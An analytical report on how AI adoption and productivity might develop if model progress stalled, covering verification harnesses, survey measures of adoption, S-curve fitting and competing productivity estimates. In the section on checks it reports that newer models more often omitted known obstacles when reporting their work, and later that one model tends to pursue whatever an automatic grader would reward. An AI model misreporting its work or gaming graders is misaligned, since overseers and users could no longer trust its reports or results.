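Post-training goes further by changing the model itself. OpenAI has released Astra for Law, a version of GPT-6.2 Astra configured for lawyers, which scored higher than the general model on a test of legal assignments, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). However, "configured" could cover instructions and tools as well as training. GPT-5.6-Cyber is a clearer case, because OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes it as GPT-5.6 Sol with further training for security work.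 Companies could keep developing specialist models like these under some versions of a selective pause.

Post-training alone can also produce a new release. The Chinese developer Z.ai kept GLM-5.2's base model for GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and improved it only through post-training. If other developers could do the same for several years, a halt to new base models would not look like a stall to their customers. But GLM-5.3 is only one release, so it can't show how many more post-training could produce before the gains ran out.

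### How a check changes what a firm can hand over

For a firm, the most valuable product improvement may be one that catches the model's mistakes. If a job has ten independent steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, it does the whole job correctly about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). If catching mistakes raises accuracy to 99% per step, the whole job is done correctly about 90% of the time.

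Now suppose the firm adds an automatic check after each step that catches 80% of errors and raises no false alarms. When the check finds an error, the model tries again, and if the second try also fails the check, the step goes to an accountant. About 1% of steps still contain an undetected error, so about 10% of finished jobs contain at least one. The check helps the firm about as much as a new model that makes a fifth as many mistakes would.

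The firm can then decide which jobs still need a full review. Suppose a review costs $20 of an accountant's time and finds every remaining error. Skipping the review makes sense when the chance of a hidden error multiplied by its cost is less than $20.

| Success per step | Errors the check catches | Jobs with a hidden error | Skip the review if an error costs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | No check | 40% | $50 |
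| 99% | No check | 10% | $210 |
| 95% | 80% | 10% | $200 |
| 99% | 80% | 2% | $1,000 |
| 95% | 98% | 1% | $1,900 |

With a check that catches 80% of errors, a firm can safely hand over expense filing, where a mistake costs $100 to fix. Tax returns, where each error costs $1,500, would need a check that catches nearly every error. Good checks are easier to build for bookkeeping than for advice, because software can compare the books with the bank balance but has no comparable way to test whether advice to a client was wise.

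The check also has to make different mistakes from the model. A model that misunderstands a tax rule will probably approve its own mistake when it reviews its work. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work. A harness that relies on the model's own account would miss those obstacles.

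Asking a model the same question several times and taking the majority answer catches fewer errors than one might expect. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test about real spreadsheets and reports. If every question were equally hard, that would mean about 91% accuracy per attempt, and a majority vote would remove nearly all the errors. If the model instead gives the same wrong answers every time, its five answers will agree and the vote will remove none.

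### Where better products stop helping

A harness can fit a test so closely that its gains don't carry over. Particle News' *ARC-AGI-3 launch exposes sharp gap between humans and top AI models* describes one, built at Duke, that took Claude from 0.25% to 97.1% on a variant of a single game. General settings, such as keeping a model's reasoning, are more likely to help elsewhere because they aren't specific to any game. Even careful builders can misjudge what will help. In the ARC-AGI-3 competition that ARC Prize (2026) reviewed in the summer, results on the public games did not predict the leaderboard, and one entry did best with its extra machinery switched off. Buyers can check whether a product's gains carry over by testing it on jobs its maker has never seen.

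Longer reasoning also has diminishing returns. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that scores typically level off as thinking time increases. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Claude Fable 5.2 leads a general index at its maximum setting but only ties with its rivals when set one level lower. Mowshowitz doubts that the maximum setting is worth its cost.

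These results support assuming different gains for different kinds of work. Where a computer can check the answer, it seems reasonable to assume that, over the first two years of a stall, better products and larger budgets will double or triple the length of task a model can finish, not counting gains from post-training. This is a judgement based mostly on cybersecurity, and METR expects the length of task models can finish to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. For work that only a person can judge, an analyst should assume a small gain until a trial with the same model shows a larger one.

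Some weaknesses are in the model itself. Mowshowitz finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and tends to pursue whatever an automatic grader would reward. A harness can make the model ask more questions before it starts, but the model still has to recognise which questions matter. ARC Prize likewise warns that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

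Poor learning from experience is the hardest weakness to fix from outside the model. GPT-6 Astra learned new games quickly by keeping notes, and needed fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. A harness can also save notes between jobs, so the accountants' model could remember that one client's financial year ends in June. But the model has to find and reread the right notes each time, and a skill such as noticing that a client's figures look wrong is hard to write down. Regular post-training on corrected work might teach that skill, given enough corrections. A firm of eight accountants might make 3,000 corrections a year, so a software company with 10,000 such firms as customers could collect 30 million, if they let it use their records.

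## Estimating how fast people and organisations take it up

Recent survey estimates of AI adoption in the United States range from 18% to 78%. Most of the surveys are sound, but they count different things. Before using any of these figures, an analyst has to decide how deeply someone must use AI to count as an adopter.

### Three depths of use

Adoption of AI ranges in depth from trying it, to using it regularly, to reorganising work around it. The eight-person accounting firm has tried AI if one person there once asked a chatbot about a tax rule. It uses AI regularly if three accountants sort clients' payments with it every week. It has reorganised around AI if the model prepares every routine return, the accountants handle only the doubtful ones, and clients pay a fixed fee because hours no longer measure the work.

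Suppose the three regular users pay for their own subscriptions. A survey of workers would count three people out of eight. The US Census Bureau's business survey would count the whole firm, if the owner knew about their use. Eurostat, the EU's statistics agency, would leave the firm out because its survey only covers firms with at least ten employees. A company that tracks business payments would find no AI spending.

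### Why surveys of the same country disagree

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compared three American surveys from late 2025. About 18% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. In a survey of individuals, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. A survey of executives implied that 78% of the workforce worked at firms that had adopted some kind of AI, or 54% counting only language models.

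Allen argues that the surveys' figures differ mainly because they count different units. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of American firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI more than small firms do. A survey that weights each firm by its number of employees therefore gives a higher figure.

Weighting probably explains less of the gap than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the bureau's survey by employment, which raised the share using AI from 18% to 32%. That accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census and executive surveys. Much of the rest must come from differences in question wording and in who answers. Allen notes that executives may feel pressure to report using AI, and that firms may think the Census question means substantial use.

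Changing the wording of a survey question can change measured AI adoption more than a year of growth does. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". It then began asking about "any of its business functions", and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from about 10% to about 18%. The economist Goldschlag gives the example of two businesses that use AI, one that needs it to make what it sells and one that only automates its customer service. The old question fits only the first.

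The wording changed again on October 19, 2026. Because of an executive order, the Census Bureau now asks about "Super Intelligence", formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). In the first results after the change, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%. International Business Times UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* notes that nobody has shown the new name caused this. Analysts should still start a new series whenever the wording changes and never calculate growth across the change.

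### How deep use goes now

The table gives recent American figures for each depth. The worker figures come from Gallup's survey for the second quarter of 2026, as described in Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (2026). The Census figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and is the last one before the name change. The small-business figures come from two private surveys, reported in PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* (2026) and The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

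| Depth | Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tried | Small businesses that have ever used AI | 88% | PYMNTS |
| Tried | Workers who use it in their job at all | 52% | Kemp |
| Tried | Firms that used it in the past two weeks | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| Regular | Small businesses that use it frequently | 44% | PYMNTS |
| Regular | Workers who use it a few times a week or more | 30% | Kemp |
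| Regular | Workers who use it daily | 15% | Kemp |
| Reorganised | Small businesses that have fully integrated it | 15% | The Tribune |

The last figure is the weakest, because it comes from graduates of a Goldman Sachs training programme, who may be keener on AI than most owners, and because each owner decided what "fully integrated" meant.

People can use AI regularly and still spend little time on it. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Daily use, though, is growing faster than occasional use. A comparison with Gallup's previous results in *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) shows that the share of American workers using AI at all rose from 50% to 52% between the first and second quarters,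 while the share using it daily rose from 13% to 15%.

Few firms seem to have reorganised around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57% of firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, and that 66% used it only to help people with their tasks. Gallup (2026) likewise concludes that for most workers AI improves existing ways of working without reinventing them.

Spending is just as uneven. Ramp, a company that handles payments for more than 85,000 American businesses, found that the median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October, according to Inc. Russia (2026). For the eight accountants, that would be about $130 a month. In the top 1% of businesses, the median was about $10,200 per employee. These figures understate light use because they leave out free tools and subscriptions that employees buy themselves. They still suggest that a small group of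 firms accounts for most of the deep use.

### Differences between countries and age groups

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each period. It starts from data on the use of its own products and adjusts for device market shares, internet access and population, according to its report *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Its worldwide estimate for the second quarter was 18.8%. Al Bayan's *الإمارات تتصدر استخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي التوليدي عالمياً بنسبة 73.3 %* (2026) gives 73.3% for the United Arab Emirates, 64.3% for Singapore, 33% for the United States and 32.3% for Germany. The American figure looks low beside Gallup's 52% of workers, which suggests the method misses some use or people overstate theirs. Microsoft's figures are safer for comparing countries than for judging the level of use in any one of them.

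In the EU, 20% of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* (2025) puts the share at 42% in Denmark and 5.2% in Romania. Businesses in both countries can buy largely the same models, so model capability cannot explain the eightfold difference. If every member state reached Denmark's level, adoption in the EU would double without any new model.

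Age matters about as much as country. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 68% of people aged 16 to 24 used generative AI in 2025, compared with 14% of those aged 55 to 74, according to IT-Online's *AI adoption accelerates, but major gaps between businesses and generations* (2026). Among older adults, 43% saw no need for it and only 12% cited a lack of skills. A product they found useful would therefore lead more of them to adopt AI than training would.

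### Fitting an S-curve

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because few people are left to persuade. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

share = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

L is the ceiling, m is the date when adoption reaches half of it, and k is the growth constant. Each year, the ratio of users to potential users who have not yet adopted grows by a factor of e^k. If the ceiling is 100%, that ratio is 1 to 4 at 20% adoption and 4 to 1 at 80%. Its logarithm rises from −ln 4 to ln 4 between those points, so going from 20% to 80% takes 2 ln 4 / k years, or about 5.5 years if k is 0.5 a year.

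The Census series under the second wording ran from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. A different curve passes exactly through those two points for each ceiling an analyst might assume:

| Assumed ceiling | k | October 2028 | October 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 | 30% | 30% |
| 60% | 0.61 | 42% | 56% |
| 100% | 0.50 | 47% | 80% |

The surveys in between barely help to choose a ceiling. For late April, the curves with 30% and 100% ceilings differ by only 0.7 points (21.4% and 20.7%), and the survey result once moved by 1.4 points in two weeks. Growth sped up after April, and 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees already use AI, which is evidence against the lowest ceiling. But nothing in the series distinguishes a 60% ceiling from a 100% ceiling.

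Even with a known ceiling, k is uncertain. If the ceiling is 100% and the two survey results are each wrong by up to 0.7 percentage points, in opposite directions, k could be between 0.41 and 0.60. Adoption would then take between 4.6 and 6.8 years to rise from 20% to 80%.

The value of k also changes over time. The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the share of EU businesses using AI as 7.7% in 2021, 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. Assuming a ceiling of 100%, k was about 0.03 a year from 2021 to 2023, 0.57 from 2023 to 2024 and 0.47 from 2024 to 2025. An analyst who fitted a curve to the 2021 and 2023 figures would have concluded that going from 20% to 80% would take about a century.

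A few months of flat data can mislead in the same way. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening* reported that the employment-weighted share of Americans using AI at work had fallen by a percentage point to 11%, and called demand surprisingly flimsy. Over the next 11 months, the share of firms using AI rose by more than seven percentage points under the new wording.

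Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* again raised the question this autumn of whether AI adoption is levelling off. In September, 55.9% of Ramp's customers paid for AI, and new customers were arriving so slowly that the company thought the market might be at the top of the S-curve. The share then rose by about one point in October, more than in August or September. Ramp's customers use more digital tools than most businesses, so they could be near their ceiling even if the wider economy is not.

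So far, better models have probably been raising the ceiling by making AI useful to more firms, which accounts for part of the measured growth. Suppose the ceiling was 50% in November 2025 and new models had raised it to 60% by October 2026. The same two survey results then give a k of only 0.31. If the ceiling stayed at 60% from then on, adoption would be 34% in October 2028 and 46% in October 2031, compared with 42% and 56% if the ceiling had been 60% all along. Extending the current trend into a stall would therefore overstate adoption, unless better products kept raising the ceiling.

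The OECD expects slower growth than a simple curve implies. It projects that about 45% of firms will use AI by 2030 unless governments do more to help, up from 20.3% in 2025, according to Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026). With a ceiling of 100%, that implies a k of about 0.23, whereas a k of 0.5 would give about 76%. The OECD projects over 80% for large firms, so much of the remaining growth would have to come from small ones.

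To estimate adoption over the next six months, an analyst can ask firms what they plan to do. TechInformed (2026) describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared such plans with what firms later did. In 2023 firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025 just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. For longer periods, a range of ceilings is better than a single curve.

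### Why reorganising takes longer than buying

Forecasters can learn little about a technology's deepest use from an S-curve fitted to purchases. The best-known evidence of a delay between purchase and deepest use comes from the economist Paul David's 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which describes American factories' 40-year wait for gains from electricity. David dated those gains to the 1920s, according to 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026).

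Those 40 years include the time factories took to buy electric motors as well as the time they took to rearrange around them. David also reported that electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. So for nearly half of the period hardly any factory had bought the technology, and during the rest purchase and rearrangement overlapped. An analyst who adds 40 years to the date when most firms have bought AI is treating time spent buying motors as time spent reorganising.

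The delay also differs between technologies. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts later found that computers had contributed at least as much to growth as electricity had at a similar stage, and much more than steam had.

Office computers are a closer precedent than motors because firms used them for some of the work they now give to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt's 2003 paper *Computing Productivity* followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. Computers gave about the return expected of any investment over one year, but the gains were up to five times larger over five to seven years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attributed the larger gains to changes in how firms organised work. This suggests that firms that reorganise at all do so within several years of buying the technology, rather than decades. But the study covered only large firms, which can afford specialists to redesign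 their work.

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also at Princeton, expect AI to follow the slower pattern. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from laboratory to economy into four stages: invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. It uses "diffusion" in a narrower sense, to mean changes to organisations, laws and customs. Second Thoughts explains that each stage depends on lessons from the later ones. In a stall, those lessons could still improve products, even if nobody could use them to train a better general model.

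Narayanan and Kapoor also dispute the popular claim that AI is spreading faster than any earlier technology. They argue that, measured by hours of use, AI may have spread more slowly than personal computers did. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* makes the popular claim, citing more than 1.2 billion users in less than three years. Generative AI also reached twice as large a share of American adults within two years of its first mass-market product as personal computers had within three. But computers were expensive, and people who bought one probably used it for more than a few minutes a week.

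The main argument for fast adoption is that AI is software, which an office can try without rebuilding anything, and that it may be able to help install itself. Second Thoughts adds that AI might adapt to an existing job, whereas earlier technologies required firms to change the job to suit the machine. Small, quick firms could also force slower rivals to follow by taking their customers. In Ramp's data, customer service's share of AI spending rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, which is some evidence that firms buy AI quickly.

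The reply is weaker for reorganisation. A model can connect the accounting firm's software and write new procedures, but it cannot decide who is responsible for a wrong return or persuade clients to accept a fixed fee. Suppose reorganising takes three years, with one year of technical work and two years of decisions, negotiation and staff changes. If AI cuts the technical work by three-quarters, reorganising takes 27 months instead of 36. To bring that down to one year, AI would have to shorten the human part as well. New firms avoid much of this work because they have no old arrangements to undo, so industries where it is easy to start a firm should change faster.

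### How a stall would affect willingness to adopt

A firm that expects a better model soon has the same reason to delay reorganising as to delay building an elaborate harness. Suppose the accounting firm could reorganise for $60,000 and save $40,000 a year. If next year's model would cut the set-up cost to $15,000, waiting a year would save $45,000 and lose $40,000, so the firm would wait. In a stall, better products might cut the cost only to $50,000. Waiting would then save $10,000 and still lose $40,000, so the firm would go ahead.

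This effect is probably small for first use, because a subscription is easy to cancel. The OECD lists obstacles for smaller firms that include money, skills, legal uncertainty and the difficulty of fitting AI into existing systems, but not waiting for a better version. American adoption has also risen while new models kept arriving. If a stall speeds anything up this way, it should be reorganisation, because its costs are large and hard to recover.

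A stall would also help testing and rule-making. Second Thoughts describes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in actual hospitals. Finding such failures takes long trials, and a two-year trial is much more useful if hospitals are still using the same model when the trial ends. Insurers could collect enough claims to price the risk, and professional bodies could write guidance that did not go out of date within months.

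Some current demand, however, depends on what people expect AI to become. Nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years, yet on average they predicted a 1.4% rise in productivity over the next three. If they were counting on better models, a stall could lead them to cut budgets for training and reorganisation before either had produced results. The fear of falling behind a rival would also weaken once AI was no longer in the news.

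Whether a stall sped up or slowed adoption would depend largely on its cause. If progress hit a technical ceiling, firms would know what they were buying and sellers would have a strong reason to help them use it, so firms might reorganise faster. A collapse in investment would hurt adoption more, because many of the heaviest users are technology firms and start-ups that depend on investors. They would cut spending first, and other firms would have fewer examples to copy. If chips were scarce, firms would be reluctant to build their work around a service that might be rationed. A deliberate pause could slow adoption or speed it up, since buyers might see it as a warning about existing models or as a sign that someone was checking them.

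No study has measured these effects together, so it seems reasonable to vary k by about a quarter in each direction. Starting from 0.5, that changes the time from 20% to 80% adoption from 5.5 years to about 4.4 or 7.4. The faster figure suits a halt caused by a technical limit, and the slower one a halt caused by a collapse of investment. Choosing a different adoption ceiling changes the results more than either adjustment, so an analyst with limited time should spend it finding out which firms would have no use for existing models.

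## Estimating the effect on output and productivity

Two well-known estimates of how much AI will add to productivity over ten years differ by a factor of 15, although both assume that the models never improve. In 2024, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated a gain of about 0.7%. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) estimated the equivalent of about 11%. Both figures refer to total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. They come from nearly the same calculation, so an analyst can find exactly what causes the difference.

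### The calculation for a technology of fixed ability

Suppose a technology makes some tasks cheaper and does nothing for the rest. To a first approximation, TFP rises by the amount saved on those tasks as a share of all costs. Economists call this Hulten's theorem. Acemoglu broke the saving into four inputs:

TFP gain = share of tasks AI can affect × share of those worth automating × saving in labour cost × labour's share of costs

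| Input | Acemoglu's value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 19.9% | Ratings of what language models could speed up |
| Worth automating within ten years | 23% | A study of the cost of computer vision |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | The average of two early trials |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | Adjusted for the kinds of work AI affects |

Multiplying the four inputs gives 0.70% over ten years, or 0.07% a year. Doubling any input doubles the result, so the most important input is the one that could be furthest off. Labour's share could not double, but the share worth automating could in principle more than quadruple. The figure used for that share was estimated from systems that each firm had to pay to have built, whereas a chatbot subscription costs a few dollars a week.

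Acemoglu thought even 0.7% was on the high side. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that the trials had mostly covered tasks that are easy for AI, and that he expected smaller savings on work that depends on context. His critics think the formula leaves too much out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through the four channels by which he said AI could raise productivity. The formula counts AI taking over tasks and AI helping people with them, but not new kinds of work or better machines in work that is already automated.

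### Why Anthropic's figure is 15 times larger

Anthropic had its model, Claude, read 100,000 anonymised conversations and estimate how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took the user with AI. The average task would have taken 1.4 hours, and AI cut the time by about 80%. Anthropic then weighted these savings by the wages paid for each kind of work, counted tasks that never appeared in the conversations as zero, and assumed that the whole American economy would adopt AI within ten years.

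The result was a rise of 1.8% a year in labour productivity, or output per hour, and 1.08% a year in total factor productivity (TFP). People sometimes compare the 1.8% with Acemoglu's 0.07%, which is a TFP figure. This exaggerates the gap, because output per hour also rises when firms respond to a new technology by investing in more equipment.

The table below breaks down the ten-year TFP gains. Anthropic did not publish a single figure for the share of work affected, so the 11% is inferred from its other figures.

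| Input | Acemoglu | Anthropic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work affected and worth automating | 4.6% | about 11% | 2.4 |
| Time or cost saved on that work | 27% | about 80% | 3.0 |
| How the saving enters the formula | as a percentage | as a logarithm | 2.0 |
| Labour's share | 57% | about 60% | 1.05 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | about 11% | 15 |

The third row is the choice between measuring a time saving as a plain percentage, as Acemoglu's method does, and using the natural logarithm of the increase in output per hour. The choice hardly matters for a saving of 27% (0.27 against 0.31), but it can double the forecast for large savings. If a task takes 80% less time, each hour produces five times as much, and the logarithm of five is 1.61, twice the 0.80 that Acemoglu's method would use. The logarithm is right if people respond to a cheaper task by having so much more of it done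 that they spend as much on it as before, while the plain percentage is right if every product needs a fixed amount of each task.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) shows how much the estimate depends on the way the speed-up is expressed. It reworked Acemoglu's formula with results from experiments on consultants, data analysts and managers, and entered the speed-up as a 175% rise in output per hour. With 19.9% of tasks affected and a labour share of 57%, that gives a gain of 20%. Entering the same speed-up as a 64% time saving gives 7%, and using the logarithm of the ratio of new to old output per hour gives 11%. The 20% figure suits an economy in which spending moves strongly towards the tasks that AI speeds up.

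That estimate also omits Acemoglu's 23% and assumes that models keep improving, with each year of progress cutting task times by 8%. Removing ten years of progress leaves a speed-up of about 20% and a total gain of about 2%. A published forecast needs this kind of correction before it can be applied to a stall.

Anthropic's 80% time saving is probably the weakest number in either estimate. It doesn't account for the time people spent checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ended. Claude was also only moderately good at estimating how long tasks take. On 1,000 real programming tasks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the time taken, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to help with, so the average saving on those conversations is a poor guide to the saving on other work of the same kind.

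In January 2026, Anthropic adjusted the estimate to account for tasks that Claude fails. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* explains that harder tasks offered larger savings, but Claude failed at them more often. According to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026), the adjustment lowered the estimated gain in labour productivity from 1.8 to 1.2 percentage points a year for tasks on the chat service, and to 1.0 for the harder mix of tasks that reached Claude through its API. These lower estimates correspond to a TFP gain of 6% to 7% over ten years, still about nine times Acemoglu's estimate.

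Failures can take away much of the time that AI saves. Suppose a job takes an accountant 90 minutes alone and 18 minutes with AI, a saving of 80%. If the model fails on a third of jobs and the accountant then has to redo those alone, the average job takes 48 minutes and the saving falls to 47%. Time spent finding the failures would reduce the saving further.

### What trials have measured

Trials at real workplaces have found much smaller savings than 80%. The best known followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company gave them an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and new or less skilled agents gained the most. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which surveys this research, notes that during outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before getting it, so some of the gain came from what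 they had learned.

For programmers, the strongest evidence comes from three experiments at large companies, including Microsoft and Accenture. The experiments covered nearly 5,000 developers and gave a randomly selected group of them access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed about 26% more tasks, though the margin of error was wide. An earlier laboratory experiment found a larger effect, with developers who used an assistant finishing one assigned programming task 55.8% faster.

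In some trials, AI has made people less accurate or slower. Consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem chosen to be beyond its abilities were 19% less likely to get the right answer. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks that 16 experienced developers were doing on software they knew well. AI made them 19% slower, yet afterwards they believed it had made them about 20% faster. When METR repeated the experiment later that year, returning developers seemed to be about 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error included no speedup. Many had begun keeping tasks they didn't want to do without AI out of the study, which probably hid some of the benefit.

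*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) found 14 studies of programmers' productivity, ten of them randomised. The studies differed a great deal in design and setting. Half took place in laboratories, and six tested GitHub Copilot, one of the earliest coding assistants. Good trials take a year or two to run and publish, so none of comparable quality covers the models of late 2026.

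An analyst also has to convert these results into time savings before using them. Completing 26% more tasks in the same time means each task takes 21% less time, and the support agents' 15% gain means each task takes 13% less. Both savings are below the 27% in Acemoglu's formula.

### Inputs for the models of December 2026

Acemoglu's inputs describe the models of 2023. The middle column below is a judgement about what existing models could do over ten years if a technical ceiling stopped progress, and the last column is a high but defensible case.

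| Input | Acemoglu, 2024 | Middle case | High case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect | 19.9% | 30% | 40% |
| Worth automating within ten years | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 60% |
| Labour's share of costs | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.7% | 3.4% | 11% |

The 40% saving comes from applying the 8% yearly improvement to older trials. Three years of improvement would raise Acemoglu's 27% to 43%, and the 21% from the developer experiments to 38%. The share of tasks is higher because current models can finish work that takes a person many hours and can operate ordinary software. The least certain input is the assumption that half of those tasks are worth automating. That share depends on prices, the cost of checking and take-up, and a chip shortage could push it back towards Acemoglu's figure.

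Using logarithms would raise the middle case from 3.4% to 4.4%. Dividing 3.4% by labour's share gives a gain of about 6% in output per hour once firms have adjusted their investment.

One check comes from research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, cited by the World Economic Forum (2026), in which workers' reported time savings came to about 1.6% of all working hours. Multiplying that by labour's share gives a TFP gain of 0.9%, already more than Acemoglu expected in ten years. The METR trial is a reason to distrust such reports, since the developers who took part thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. People may also spend the time they save on something other than producing more. Nine in ten executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity.

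### Weak links

Fast steps do not help much when slow ones hold up the result. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, calls the slow steps weak links. *Bridging Distant Ideas* describes a model by Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which AI can automate both producing goods and finding ideas, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, so growth depends increasingly on the labour that improves slowly.

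Suppose the accounting firm spends three hours on a tax return, two preparing it and one talking to the client and signing it off. The table shows what happens if AI speeds up only the preparation.

| Speed of preparation | Time per return | Returns per week, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 180 minutes | 1 |
| 5 times faster | 84 minutes | 2.1 |
| 10 times faster | 72 minutes | 2.5 |
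| Instant | 60 minutes | 3 |

Doing the preparation ten times faster instead of five times faster raises the firm's output by only 17%. The firm would therefore lose little from a stall if a better model would only have sped up the same preparation. It would lose more if the better model could have taken over part of the hour with the client.

The argument has good replies. Firms can redesign a slow step instead of waiting for a machine to do it. The accountants, for example, could replace most client meetings with an online questionnaire, which needs no new model. Customers also buy more of what has become cheap, and people whose work has been automated can move to the slow steps. These adjustments take time, so weak links should limit output more in the first few years than after ten years.

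Analysts sometimes calculate a gain with Acemoglu's formula and then reduce it for weak links. This counts the weak links twice, because the formula with plain percentages already includes no gain from unaffected tasks and assumes that each product needs a fixed amount of every task. A further reduction makes sense for estimates that use logarithms, or where saved time is wasted, as when the accountants finish one return early but cannot start the next until a client sends the receipts.

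### The productivity J-curve

A firm that reorganises around AI incurs costs before it benefits, and the accounts record those costs but not what the firm has built. Suppose one of the eight accountants spends a year redesigning how the firm works. The firm works the same number of hours but produces an eighth less for its clients, so its measured productivity falls by 12.5%. It has gained new procedures and trained staff, but statisticians don't count these as output. They would have counted an office building if the accountant had spent the year putting one up.

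Once the new procedures are in use, the error reverses. They increase output, but since nobody recorded them as an asset, the extra output looks like pure productivity growth. Measured productivity therefore follows a rough J-shaped curve, dipping and then rising steeply. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist who developed the idea with Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock, explains it in a paper for the Economic Innovation Group (2026). The three found that with earlier technologies, measured productivity could be too low for well over a decade, with a cumulative error of more than 10%.

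The J-curve's weakness as an explanation is that it can be used to explain away any disappointing productivity figure. Measured productivity would be low if firms were investing heavily in reorganisation, but also if AI were not much use. To tell these apart, an analyst needs evidence of the investment itself, and so far there is little. In the Census Bureau's data, two-thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with their existing tasks, and such firms have made little hidden investment that could raise productivity later.

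A stall would probably bring the upward part of the curve forward. Firms would no longer have to redesign their work for each new generation of models, so they would spend less on reorganising while still benefiting from the changes they had already made. Measured productivity growth could therefore speed up two or three years after models stopped improving, and observers might wrongly conclude that models were still getting better.

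### What official statistics show

American productivity growth has picked up, but the timing does not fit AI well. *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (The Tribune, 2026) reports that output per hour outside farming grew by 2.2% a year from late 2019 to the third quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The 3.6% in the title is one quarter's growth at an annual rate. Growth over the year to September was 2.1%, slightly below the average since 2019. In February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) had reported a claim that productivity growth doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the J-curve's harvest phase. The figures for the year to September show no further acceleration.

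Syverson dates the faster productivity growth from mid-2022, when spending on AI was still small, and points out that Americans had begun starting more businesses and changing jobs more often during the pandemic. He also found that sectors that used AI more had contributed more to the rise in productivity growth, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. The main exception was retail, which improved a lot but used little AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but there is no good reason to do so. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), likewise concludes that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small and that the recent pickup mostly has older causes.

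The effect of AI is clearer in spending. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate the effect of data-centre construction on American GDP. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Furman assumed that three-quarters of this extra spending went on imports, which add nothing to American output, and estimated that it had raised GDP by only about 0.3%. Including the accompanying rise in share prices, the effect was about 0.6%. He described the signs of higher productivity as "debatable and not large" and left them out of the estimate.

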